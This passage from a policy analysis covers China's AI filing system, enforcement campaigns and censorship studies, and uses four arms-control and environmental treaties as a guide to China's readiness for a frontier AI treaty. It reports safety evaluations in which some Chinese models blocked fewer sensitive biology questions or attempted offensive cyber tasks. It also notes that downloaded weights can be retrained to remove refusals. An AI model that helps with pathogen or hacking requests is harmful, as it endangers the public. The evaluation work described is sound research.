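| June 2026 | 988 | 120 | 598 | 68 | Yicai |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 124 | 731 | 133 | Yicai |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 133 | 955 | 224 | Cyberspace Administration of China |

Filings rose from about 37 a month in 2025 to about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. Registrations, the easier route for apps built on a filed model, grew faster and overtook filings in the summer. In late April the CAC started a campaign that checked, among other things, whether companies had registered their AI, and this may have prompted some app makers to register.

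The CAC's totals equal the sum of the additions, so officials do not seem to subtract services that have closed. The 1,245 is therefore probably the number of filings ever completed, and fewer services may be running today.

The notices also leave out refused and abandoned applications, so they don't show what share of applicants complete the filing. The 1,245 completed filings could have come from 1,300 applications, which would make the procedure close to a formality, or from 5,000, which would make it a severe filter.

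Beijing's city government presents quick approval as an achievement. In February 2026 it announced that it had cut the average filing time to two months by giving companies one-on-one guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The city had 216 filed models, the most in the country. This guidance may help companies fix real faults, but it could also simply teach them how to pass the review.

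In its latest notice, the CAC recorded a change to only one service's filing information in September and October. Developers update their models often, so most updates apparently go unrecorded. Outsiders therefore cannot assume that officials tested the current version of a service on the list.

### Enforcement campaigns

The CAC does much of its visible enforcement through campaigns, in which local offices and platforms concentrate on a few problems for several months. The 2026 campaign was due to last four months. It targeted disinformation, harm to minors and distorted versions of classic literature, and examined large models' registration and safety reviews, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026).

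Its results can be compared with those of the first phase in 2025, which MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* summarizes.

| Action | 2025, first phase | 2026, first phase | 2026, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI products, websites or apps dealt with | More than 3,500 | More than 14,000 | More than 2,400 |
| Items of content removed | More than 960,000 | More than 6 million | More than 5.6 million |
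| Accounts dealt with | Nearly 3,700 | More than 26,000 | More than 49,000 |
| Source | MLex | Xinhua | Xinhua |

The increase could mean that officials worked harder, that people broke the rules more often, or that the CAC counted more kinds of product. In June 2025, Shanghai alone reported removing more than 820,000 posts and about 2,700 AI agents, according to TechNode (2025). CGTN's *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025), published nine days later, gives a national total that also includes agents, so either Shanghai accounted for most of that total or the offices counted differently.

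By the end of June 2026, 1,586 services and apps had completed a filing or registration. Officials dealt with about nine times as many AI products (14,000) in the campaign's first phase. Many of these products were probably small agents on larger platforms, and such agents may not need their own filing. Failure to file was one of the first phase's targets, but the CAC did not publish a breakdown by offence.

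The example cases officials publicized from the second phase include AI videos that rewrite *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* and *Journey to the West*, fake disaster scenes, face swaps of public figures, disturbing cartoons for children and software that runs fake accounts. Xinhua lists one group of cases against AI products themselves, in which agents on several platforms produced obscene material. None of the cases concerns weapons, hacking or loss of control.

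The first phase came a little closer to addressing frontier risks. Officials commended the developer MiniMax for blocking attempts to use AI to write viruses and phishing software, Xinhua reported. They also commended Zhipu for checking conversations in which a user's intention changes over several turns, and DeepSeek for screening training data for samples planted to manipulate a model. All three measures could help against serious misuse, but the CAC gave no results, so it is impossible to tell how well they work.

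Penalties in named cases have been mild. In April 2026 regulators summoned the operators of three ByteDance products over labelling failures: the video editor Jianying, the chatbot app Maoxiang and the image and video generator Jimeng AI. They issued warnings and ordered corrections, according to DoNews, a Chinese technology news site. Officials can also fine companies and remove apps from stores or shut them down. The second-phase notice mentions all these measures for operators that refuse to make corrections, but doesn't specify the size of fines. Removal could be a much greater threat than a fine to a company that depends on China's app stores.

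### How many labels are missing?

Measuring compliance with the labelling rules would require two numbers:

compliance rate = correctly labelled items ÷ all items that need a label

Officials mostly publish the number of breaches they have dealt with. In February 2026, for instance, the CAC announced action against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items in a campaign on unlabelled AI content, according to TechNode (2026). The removals would amount to about 5% of AI-generated items if platforms had carried 10 million in that period, but only about 0.05% if they had carried a billion. The removed items also included fabricated stories and impersonations, which can be illegal even with a label.

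A campaign on short videos gives some idea of how many labels platforms can fix when the CAC pushes them. In nearly two months, large platforms corrected or added labels about 1.275 million times and removed some 241,000 videos, according to TMTPost's *中央网信办从严处置一批短视频内容标注不规范的账号和平台* (2026). However, the published cases concern staged scenes, such as actors posing as struggling delivery riders, and it is unclear how many of the corrections involved AI.

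An independent test could measure compliance more directly. Researchers could make 1,000 clips with Chinese apps, post them on several platforms and count how many viewers see with a notice. Suppose 95% of the clips leave the app with correct metadata, 80% of those keep it until someone uploads them, and platforms read it correctly in 90% of the remaining cases. Metadata would then lead to a notice for about 68% of the clips:

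0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 ≈ 0.68

These percentages are invented, but they show how small failures at each stage can add up. Regulators could also use the test to decide whether to put pressure on the app makers or the platforms.

### What Chinese models refuse to say

The evidence on political censorship is better. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. Four came from China: BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot and DeepSeek. The other five were two versions of Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

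Pan and Xu chose subjects that the Chinese government had good reason to consider sensitive. They drew on events the government had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports about China, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before it banned the whole site in 2015.

The Chinese models refused between 30% and 60% of the questions, while the foreign models refused no more than 3%, according to a summary by CEIAS, a Central European research institute on Asia. Pan and Xu found that when the Chinese models did answer, their answers tended to be shorter and less accurate. These flaws can be harder for a user to notice than a refusal, for example when an answer leaves out an arrest or gives the wrong reason for a protest.

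One limitation is that Pan and Xu compiled the questions in June 2023, before the Interim Measures took effect and before TC260 wrote its standard for the filing. That standard now limits needless refusals, so companies have a reason to train models to give the official answer where an older model would have refused. Refusal rates could therefore fall even if censorship does not loosen.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a measure that can detect this. In its evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI (2025) calculated the average share of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points that a model's answers agreed with. An answer that agreed with one of four listed talking points would score 25%. The score depends on who writes the list, since agreeing with a government's statement is not always a sign of censorship. CAISI added questions after an earlier DeepSeek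 evaluation, so the scores in the two reports are not directly comparable.

### Regulation or training data?

Chinese models might avoid political subjects for several reasons. Their developers may have trained them to refuse, or added a filter, to pass the filing. The models also learned from an internet that the state had censored for years before chatbots existed. The developers were also subject to older laws on online content, so they would probably have censored their chatbots even without the 2023 measures.

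Pan and Xu tried to rule out a simpler explanation, that Chinese models were just weaker or made for a different market. If that fully explained the gap between Chinese and foreign models, the gap should be about as large on less sensitive questions. They found a smaller gap on 30 such questions.

The comparison can be written as a difference between two gaps:

extra refusal = (Chinese rate − foreign rate on sensitive questions) − (Chinese rate − foreign rate on less sensitive questions)

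Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese models refuse 45% of the sensitive questions and 5% of the others, while foreign models refuse 2% and 1%. The gap between them is 43 percentage points on sensitive questions and 4 on the others, so the extra refusal is 39 points. Subtracting the second gap removes the effect of anything that makes Chinese models refuse more on every subject, such as general caution or weak language skills.

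But it cannot separate the effects of regulation from those of censored training data, because both are greatest on sensitive subjects. The type of failure is some evidence of the cause. A model trained on little text about an event is likely to give a short or mistaken answer, while a consistent refusal more often comes from deliberate training or a filter. Pan and Xu found many failures of both types, so training data and developers' choices probably both contribute.

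Foreign models also learn from Chinese text, which complicates the matter further. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* introduced a program that distinguishes sanitized Chinese text from other text with 91% accuracy, and used it to find signs of censorship bias in every model tested. Fortune (2026) reports that a more recent study in *Nature*, investigating the influence of China's media, identified more than three million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open data set for training language models. Fortune also notes that the research does not show that Beijing deliberately manipulated American companies' models.

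Some of the bias in American models may come from sources other than Chinese data. The OECD's *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, describes research in which American models often refused to criticize authoritarian leaders but readily criticized democratic ones. The entry attributes this partly to the models' safety mechanisms. A rule against insulting people could have this effect if developers applied it unevenly.

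Chinese regulators are in a better position than academics to separate the causes. They can isolate the effect of the filter by comparing their test accounts with and without moderation. To isolate the effect of refusal training, they would also need the model as it was before that training. Outside researchers can do part of this with open models, by comparing the downloaded model's answers with those of the company's chatbot.

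### Tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards

CAISI has published the most direct tests of Chinese models by a foreign government. They measure what a model can do and whether its safeguards stop it from helping someone misuse that ability.

CAISI, which is part of the US standards institute NIST, made its first large comparison in September 2025, covering three DeepSeek models and four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* concluded that the DeepSeek models were behind in performance, cost, security and adoption. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that the model's capabilities were about eight months behind the frontier. Weak safeguards become more dangerous as that gap closes, because the models they guard are more capable.

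In July 2026 CAISI published an assessment of Zhipu's GLM-5.2. The full report found that the model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models used for comparison. But the model seemed harder to manipulate than other open Chinese models CAISI had tested (NIST, 2026). The Chinese developers all work under the same filing standard, so this difference probably comes from the companies' own choices.

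The same month, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which performed better than GLM-5.2 on the same preliminary tests. CAISI reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to exploit software flaws or carry out offensive operations. This is worrying, but harder to interpret than a failure to refuse questions about a pathogen, because security professionals need to find and demonstrate flaws to fix them. A model that refused all such work would be less useful to defenders.

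CAISI's mission also includes representing US interests abroad and ensuring US "dominance" of international standards, according to NIST. The Trump administration ordered the DeepSeek comparison, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, promoted it as a test of "American vs. adversary AI", MeriTalk reports. This could affect which models CAISI tests, what it compares them with and which results it emphasizes, but it does not make the measurements wrong. Researchers can repeat many of the tests on open models, which provides some protection against bias.

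Concordia AI, based in Beijing, runs a monitoring platform that tracks models from 15 leading developers, including American and Chinese ones. It covers cyber attacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. Repeating similar tests over time shows trends that a single evaluation would miss. Concordia wants governments and companies to take frontier risks more seriously, and it helped write the framework with yellow and red lines, so it has a reason to draw attention to models that cross a threshold. It also has reasons to stay on good terms with Chinese companies and officials.

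The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit, grades nine developers on what they do about safety. Three are Chinese: Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Zhipu. Moonshot is not included. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) explains that seven outside reviewers graded the companies on 37 indicators, mainly from public documents and a survey. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not answer the survey. Plans for preventing existential catastrophe were the weakest area across the industry, in American companies as well as Chinese ones.

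A company that tests carefully but publishes little can score badly under this method. This makes DeepSeek hard to judge, because it reportedly tests for dangerous capabilities privately. FLI says it intends the grades to put "reputational pressure" on companies, so rewarding disclosure suits its purpose. For a treaty, though, it would matter whether a company has no safeguards or keeps them secret.

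### Political questions and dangerous requests compared

Do Chinese models refuse political questions more reliably than dangerous requests? The most relevant results come from different models, tested under different conditions.

| | Political questions | Dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | Pan and Xu, at Stanford and Princeton | US government, with Britain for Kimi K3 |
| Chinese models | BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot, DeepSeek | GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 |
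| Age of the evidence | Questions from June 2023 | Results from July 2026 |
| Main result | Refused 30–60%, compared with at most 3% for foreign models | GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than US models; Kimi K3 attempted offensive cyber tasks |

Chinese models refused political questions much more often than foreign models did, but the one Chinese model with a comparable biology result refused less often than foreign models in that field. If Chinese developers were simply more cautious in general, their models should have refused more in both fields. This pattern is what we would expect if companies put most of their effort into the refusals that the filing process tests.

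The Chinese models do not reliably refuse political questions. They still answered 40% to 70% of Pan and Xu's questions, although some of those answers were inaccurate. Another possible explanation for the biology result is that GLM-5.2 fell short of an unusually high standard, since American developers have spent years working to prevent biological misuse, with help from government laboratories.

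How evaluators access a model also matters, because they may bypass the filters on the company's own chatbot. Kimi's public app might block some requests that the model itself attempts. The public chatbot may also be stricter than the underlying model on political topics.

A fair test would put both sorts of request to the same version of each model, in Chinese and English, with and without the company's filters. It would include harmless questions on the same subjects, to detect models that refuse anything about viruses or protests. Testers would then reword the forbidden requests and try again. A model might refuse 95% of direct questions on both subjects but comply after far fewer rewordings on one of them. Testers would learn more about its training from that difference than from the initial refusals.

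### Models anyone can download

Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which creates a problem for rules that regulate services. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without its developer, and most of the controls that Chinese law places on a public chatbot then disappear.

| Control | Public chatbot in China | Weights on a user's own computer |
|---|---|---|
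| Identity checks and usage logs | The company keeps them | None |
| Blocked keywords and moderation | The company runs them | Only if the user adds them |
| Refusals learned in training | Present | Present until someone retrains the model |
| Labels on AI output | The company adds them | The user can leave them out |
| Suspension | The CAC can order it | Existing copies keep working |

Refusals learned in training are part of a model's weights, so a foreign user who runs a Chinese model may get its political answers as well as its refusals to help with weapons. Users can remove both. Pan and Xu's comparison included one model altered in this way, "Llama2-uncensored", which someone made from Meta's Llama 2.

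Chinese rules have some effect on open models. A company in China that builds a public chatbot on downloaded weights still has to file or register it, and app stores check that it has. Officials can also order Chinese websites, but not foreign ones, to take files down. Xinhua reports that officials removed nine open-source data sets in the first phase of the 2026 campaign.

This may be an acceptable loss for content control, because the CAC cares most about what large numbers of people in China see, and few of them will run a large model at home. Biological weapons are different because one capable user, in any country, could be enough to cause great harm. A treaty on frontier risks would therefore have to require tests before a developer published a model's weights, even if the developer never offered a chatbot. Zhipu waited two weeks before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, which shows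 that such a pause is practical.

### What a foreign government could check

Open weights would also help a treaty, because a foreign government can test an open Chinese model without China's permission, as the United States has done with models from DeepSeek and Zhipu. It can choose its own questions, repeat them as often as it likes and retrain the model to see how easily the safeguards can be removed. It can do some of this with models available only through a website or API, but only until the company blocks its accounts.

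The filing record itself is much harder to check.

| What a foreign government might want to know | Can it find out alone? | How, or why not |
|---|---|---|
| Has this service completed the filing? | Yes | It can compare the number on the app with the CAC's list |
| How does the released model behave? | Largely | It can test the weights or the public service |
| Did officials test this version? | No | The public notices do not follow each update |
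| What did the company's assessment find? | No | The CAC does not publish the reports |
| How many services failed or gave up? | No | The CAC counts only those that finished |
| What can an unreleased model do? | No | Outsiders have no access to it, and it may not need a filing |

Even the first check could be useful on a larger scale. Suppose a foreign embassy picks 200 public AI services at random from Chinese app stores and finds that ten display no valid number. It would estimate that 5% of such services break the display rule, with the real share probably between about 3% and 9%. By repeating the check every six months, it could tell whether compliance was improving without relying on the CAC's campaign figures.

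But this would measure only whether companies display a number, not whether officials tested their models properly. To check the testing, both governments could examine the same model separately and exchange results. If Chinese officials had approved a model that gave foreign testers serious help with a pathogen, the foreign government could ask which tests the officials had run. It can already test public models, but it would need China's cooperation to test one that the developer had kept private.

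## China's record of turning domestic rules into treaty obligations

Foreign experts would need China's cooperation to examine a model that its developer keeps private, and governments usually secure that kind of cooperation by treaty. China has accepted foreign scrutiny before, including more than 300 international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But it has also gone 30 years without ratifying a nuclear test ban, and some Chinese factories apparently made an ozone-destroying gas after a global ban. These three cases and China's controls on nuclear exports are a better guide to how it treats binding limits than its AI declarations and talks, which impose none. Well-developed domestic rules did not lead China into the treaty in any of the four cases. China usually made the commitment first and wrote the detailed rules later.

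### Who negotiates and who ratifies

Under the Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties (1990), the Foreign Ministry, or another ministry working with it, proposes a treaty and drafts the Chinese text. The State Council approves the draft and appoints the negotiators, who must seek approval again if the talks produce major changes. The steps after signature depend on the kind of agreement.

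| Kind of agreement | Who takes the final decision | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty or "important agreement" | The NPC Standing Committee | Limits on training, with foreign inspectors |
| Other agreement that needs formal approval | The State Council | Detailed rules for an incident channel |
| Agreement in a ministry's own name | The ministry, or the State Council on major issues | An exchange of testing methods |

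The Standing Committee must decide whether to ratify political treaties and those about borders, extradition or judicial assistance. It must also decide when a treaty conflicts with Chinese law or the parties have agreed that it needs ratification. A frontier AI treaty would almost certainly need the Committee's decision, because the other parties would insist on ratification and a duty to admit inspectors might conflict with Chinese secrecy rules. Amendments follow a similar procedure, so a treaty that fixed a compute threshold in its main text could be slow to update.

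A ministry can act faster on matters within its own powers. The industry ministry could perhaps agree with a foreign institute to compare safety tests. It is less clear whether the CAC could do the same, because the law refers to government departments and the CAC is formally a Party body.

The Party leadership decides on anything important before the legislature votes. Regulations in force since January 2023 require officials to report to the Party's Central Committee any treaties that involve vital national interests before concluding them, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022). Ministry lawyers must also check each text against domestic law and China's existing treaties before anyone signs it.

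In practice, the procedure has been looser than the law suggests. In his 2017 essay *Chinese Foreign Relations Law*, Cai points out that China concluded treaties from October 1987 to December 1990 with no procedural law in force. He also found that the State Council had itself approved many tax and investment agreements that it should have sent to the Standing Committee. He argues that Chinese institutions are supposed to cooperate with one another, not check one another. Ratification is therefore unlikely to stop a treaty that the leaders want, and neither the courts nor the legislature is likely to make the government comply if it later changes its mind.

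### How a treaty takes effect at home

China's constitution does not settle whether a treaty automatically becomes domestic law. The *Law on Foreign Relations*, in force since July 2023, partly addresses the question. Article 30 commits the state to fulfil its treaties in good faith but forbids treaties that contravene the constitution. According to Mo (2025), in *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People’s Republic of China*, this is the first Chinese statute to explicitly rank the constitution above treaties.

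Article 31 matters more for an AI treaty. It requires the state to take "due measures" to carry out its treaties, but adds that doing so "shall not undermine the sovereignty of the State, national security and public interests" (translation published by Xinhua, *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China*, 2023). Rudolf (2023), in *China's Foreign Relations Law*, calls this the most concerning provision in the law because its terms are vague and officials' idea of harm may change over time.

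If a treaty let foreign experts examine a model in a Chinese data centre, an official could cite Article 31 to turn them away, since almost anything about a leading AI model can be said to affect national security. The refusal might be lawful in China but still break the treaty, because under international law a state's own legislation does not excuse a breach. Negotiators could reduce the risk by stating exactly what inspectors may see and what a host may withhold.

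Chinese courts apply some treaties directly. Under guidance in force since January 2024, judges in civil and commercial cases with a foreign element follow the treaty where it differs from Chinese law, unless China has made a reservation. The court's announcement, translated by Du and Yang (2024) in *Promulgation of the Interpretation of the Supreme People’s Court*, also includes an exception for sovereignty, security and public interests. The guidance would help a foreign company in a contract dispute, but it does not let anyone sue to make a regulator test a model. To impose that kind of duty, China would need regulations addressed to developers and officials, as it did with chemicals.

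### The order of events in four cases

| Treaty | China signed or joined | China ratified | Main domestic rules | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Signed 1993 | 1997 | Regulations of December 1995 | Declarations and international inspections |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Joined March 1992 | Not a separate step, since China joined by accession | Export regulations of September 1997 | Export licences and assurances from buyers |
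| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Signed September 1996 | Not yet | Voluntary halt to testing | Monitoring stations, but no on-site inspections |
| Montreal Protocol | Joined 1991 | Not a separate step, since China joined by accession | Regulations of 2010 on ozone-depleting substances | National ban, with illegal production afterwards |

### Chemical weapons: rules before ratification

China seems to have issued its chemical regulations because of the convention. It signed the convention in 1993, and the State Council issued the regulations on 27 December 1995, more than a year before ratification. ChemRadar's *What is the background for the revision* (2024), an article on a trade website, describes the regulations as a means of fulfilling the convention. China used the years between signature and ratification to prepare. This case still comes closest to the sequence that optimists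 about China's AI rules have in mind, because the domestic regulations were in place before China was bound.

China's State Council's *Administrative Rules on Monitored Chemicals of the People's Republic of China* (1995) cover making, trading and using the listed chemicals anywhere in the country. The rules categorize chemicals by how they could contribute to a weapon. Category 1 contains chemicals that can themselves serve as chemical weapons. A factory cannot escape the rules by keeping a dangerous chemical for its own use, whereas an AI developer can avoid the generative AI filing by not releasing a model to the public. A frontier AI rule built on the chemical model would apply based on what a system can do, whether or not it has been released.

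China then added a list of controlled chemicals in 1996 and implementing rules in 1997. It also built an administration that extends to city and county level in places with a large chemical industry. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the national implementation office is in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also co-signs AI rules. One of China's main AI ministries thus has experience with an international inspection regime, though its expertise in chemicals would be of little use in testing a language model.

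When China ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, it declared that it had once run a small offensive chemical weapons programme, which it says it has dismantled. *China Chemical Overview*, published by the American nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports about 300 inspections, which were meant to confirm China's declarations. The US has in the past accused China of declaring too little, although a State Department report of March 2012 listed no compliance problem. That report is old, and inspections of declared sites cannot rule out undeclared ones.

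The inspections still weaken the argument that China would never let foreigners check a sensitive industry. China's implementation of the convention also suggests that it might need less new legislation than such a sensitive subject would seem to require. The implementing measures that its Ministry of Foreign Affairs cites are regulations, lists and detailed rules, not a special statute. Ratification already gives a treaty the Standing Committee's approval, so the State Council may be able to handle much of the implementation.

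### Nuclear exports: a commitment with the details left for later

China criticized the Non-Proliferation Treaty for more than 20 years before joining it in March 1992. The treaty allows China to keep its nuclear weapons but forbids it to help other countries acquire them. When it joined, China had already regulated nuclear materials at home since 1987 and had voluntarily placed civilian facilities under international safeguards in 1988, but its export controls were much less developed.

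Two years after China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Hu (1994) found that it had accepted the principles of non-proliferation but that its export practice still fell short of them. China published regulations on nuclear exports in September 1997, five and a half years after accession. Before that, an interim directive required exporters to confirm that the receiving facility was under international safeguards and to obtain a certificate from the importing government.

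The 1997 regulations made these checks firmer and more general. According to a summary by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, only organizations chosen by the State Council could export nuclear items. The buyer's government had to promise peaceful use, international safeguards, physical protection and no transfer to a third country without China's consent. Officials could suspend exports if the buyer broke its promises, and could punish exporters who broke the rules. China also said it had a catch-all power to refuse a licence for a risky item that wasn't on any control list. An AI regulator would need a similar power, because any list of dangerous capabilities will soon be incomplete.

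China joined the Zangger Committee, a group of nuclear exporters, in October 1997. It began regulating nuclear items with both civilian and weapons uses in 1998 and joined the larger Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. The group's standards did not apply to earlier contracts, so China could honour its new commitment and still keep an agreement, completed just before it joined, to supply Pakistan with a reactor. Arms Control Today, an American journal, noted that later revisions to the export rules did not appear to affect that agreement.

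*China's Evolving Nuclear Export Control Regime* (2019) links the early shift to security and to China's wish for an international environment that favoured economic growth. American incentives probably helped too. In October 1997, a month after the new regulations, President Clinton announced that he would let a long-dormant agreement on civilian nuclear trade take effect. McGuire fears a similar bargain over AI chips, in which China offers restraint in return for technology, though in the nuclear case the restraint took the form of published rules that lasted.

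China's institutions also changed after it made its commitments. Gill and Medeiros, two American specialists on Chinese security policy, describe how China adopted a legal system of export controls in the 1990s while new groups of officials gained influence over arms control. The Foreign Ministry set up an arms control department in 1997. Those officials then had a professional interest in keeping China in the agreements. China's AI safety association also grew out of international contacts, but it has no comparable place in the government.

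Good rules did not guarantee that every exporter followed them. A study published by the UK government concluded that China's regulations reflected the main international standards, and that the next big challenge was enforcing them consistently across the country.

### The test ban: signed, observed and unratified

China carried out its last declared nuclear test on 29 July 1996. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty about two months later, on the day the treaty opened for signature. It has maintained a voluntary halt to testing since then but has never ratified the treaty.

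A lack of domestic regulation cannot explain this. China's government runs its own nuclear tests, so it could stop them without supervising thousands of companies. The legal procedure is not an obstacle either, since the Standing Committee ratified the agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization within four months of signature.

The nuclear test ban treaty's rules for entry into force give China a reason to wait. Forty-four named states must ratify the treaty before it takes effect, and nine have not, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. If China ratified alone, it would give up some freedom to resume testing, while the United States, where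 the Trump administration has threatened to test again, would still not be bound.

A frontier AI treaty could stall the same way, even with only two essential members. Each would prefer the other to ratify first, and a treaty missing either one would leave some of the world's best developers unregulated. The two governments could agree to ratify on the same day, but that would help only if both had already decided to join.

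China's objections during the negotiations are also relevant to AI because they concerned who could start an inspection and on what evidence. According to the Indian think tank Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies (2026), China opposed letting countries combine data from the international monitoring network with their own intelligence, such as satellite images, to justify an inspection. China argued that this would favour the United States and Russia, which had the best equipment. It would have the same complaint about an AI treaty that let an American agency use its intelligence on Chinese data centres to demand an inspection.

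China also wanted two-thirds of the treaty's 51-member Executive Council to approve each inspection. The final text requires 30 votes in favour:

two-thirds of 51 = 34 votes

China's proposal would have allowed a country accused of testing to block an inspection if 18 members declined to support it, whereas the final text requires 22. The four-vote difference could decide a close case, and it suggests that China was bargaining over how inspections would work rather than rejecting them altogether.

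Although China has not ratified the treaty, its signature has had practical effects. During an October 2025 visit by Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's organization, China began certifying two more seismic stations for the monitoring network, Global Times (2025) reports. But on-site inspections, the system's strongest tool, cannot begin until the treaty enters into force, as VCDNP (2026), a Vienna research centre on disarmament, explains. President Trump has accused China and Russia of secret tests, which both deny, and nobody yet has the right to send inspectors to check.

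### CFC-11: a national ban and a gas in the wind

China joined the Montreal Protocol in 1991, a year after richer countries agreed to set up a fund to help developing countries comply. Under the treaty, the world was to stop producing CFC-11, a gas once used to expand foam insulation that damages the ozone layer, by 2010. China had a national ban by then, but emissions from the east of the country began to rise again in 2013.

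Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, found the source from outside the country. They used frequent air measurements from two island stations, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. When the wind blows from a place that emits CFC-11, the level at a station rises above the normal background. Computer models of the wind estimate how much each region's emissions would add:

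measured level = background + (sensitivity to A × emissions from A) + (sensitivity to B × emissions from B) + …

Sensitivity is how much the station's reading rises for each unit a region emits, and it changes with the weather. A simplified example shows how these changes can separate the emissions of two regions. On Monday, each gigagram (1,000 tonnes) that region A emits per year adds 2 units to the reading, and each gigagram from region B adds 0.5. The station measures 15 units above background. On Thursday, after the wind has shifted, the sensitivities are 0.5 for A and 1 for B, and the station measures 5.5. Only emissions of 7 gigagrams a year from A and 2 from B fit both readings.

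The real calculation covers many regions and has to allow for errors in the measurements and the simulated winds. Rigby and colleagues estimated that eastern mainland China emitted 7.0 ± 3.0 gigagrams a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. The margin is one standard deviation, so a 95% range would run from roughly 1 to 13. It is therefore much more certain that emissions rose than how much they rose. The increase came mainly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces and accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. Too few stations elsewhere measure often enough to locate all of the remainder.

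New production in breach of the protocol was the most likely explanation. The measurements could not show which industry was responsible, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*, but earlier reports by the Environmental Investigation Agency and The New York Times had pointed to Chinese foam manufacturers. Chinese authorities had also found and closed some illegal plants.

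Emissions then fell quickly. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021) used the same two stations and put eastern China's emissions at 5.0 ± 1.0 gigagrams in 2019, compared with an average of about 7.2 in 2008–2012. Emissions of related chemicals had dropped a year or two earlier, which suggests production was already declining in 2017 and 2018. The 2019 study therefore cannot have started the decline, although earlier reports of the global rise may have contributed. Some damage is still to come because foam made with the gas releases it slowly over many years.

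This evidence does not indicate that the central government wanted the protocol to fail. It had accepted the ban, but some producers ignored it for years without being stopped. The outside measurements made the problem hard to deny and showed which provinces to search. They also made it possible to confirm the improvement without relying on China's own enforcement figures.

### What these cases cannot show about AI

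These four treaties are not a random sample of China's commitments, and treaties in other areas, such as trade or human rights, might give a different impression. Even a perfect record in four randomly chosen cases would prove little, since the real failure rate could still be as high as 53% at 95% confidence.

All four commitments also date from 1991 to 1997, when China was much poorer and had more to gain from acceptance by the existing powers. It gave up relatively little, since it kept its nuclear weapons, had just finished a series of tests, described its chemical weapons programme as small and already dismantled, and had substitutes for CFC-11. A limit on frontier AI would restrict a technology in which China is trying to catch up and for which it has no substitute.

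The order of events also differs, because China already has detailed AI rules but no AI treaty to carry out. The four cases therefore don't directly test the optimists' claim that such rules make a later commitment more likely. They do show that China can sign a treaty first and build the administration for it afterwards, though in the nuclear case the detailed export rules took more than five years. An AI treaty would need working controls sooner than that.

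Local evasion may be less of a problem with frontier AI than with foam manufacturing. A small factory can use a banned gas unnoticed, but training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips and a lot of electricity, and officials already know most of the companies that could do it. The greater danger is that a well-known developer breaks the treaty with the government's knowledge.

Outsiders would also have much less to measure.

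| Activity | What outsiders can detect from a distance | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test | Seismic waves and radioactive gases | Very small explosions |
| CFC-11 production | The gas in air downwind | The factory responsible |
| Chemical weapons production | Usually little | The purpose of the chemicals |
| Training a frontier model | Large data centres, their power supply and some chip purchases | What the chips are computing and what the model can do |

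A satellite can show that a data centre is busy, but not whether a company is using it to serve customers, run weather forecasts or train a dangerous model. Detection may also come too late. The study that traced the rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China came six years after the rise began, whereas a developer can finish a large training run in a few months and copy the result in hours.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer model for AI than the ozone treaty, even though remote measurement worked for CFCs. Much of the chemical industry is legitimate, and outsiders cannot tell from a distance what a plant is making, so countries declare their activities and inspectors check the declarations on site. China has been subject to this arrangement for almost 30 years. But AI inspections would carry a greater commercial risk, because an inspector with full access to a model's weights could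 copy the whole product, whereas a chemical inspector can confirm what is in a tank without taking anything of great commercial value.
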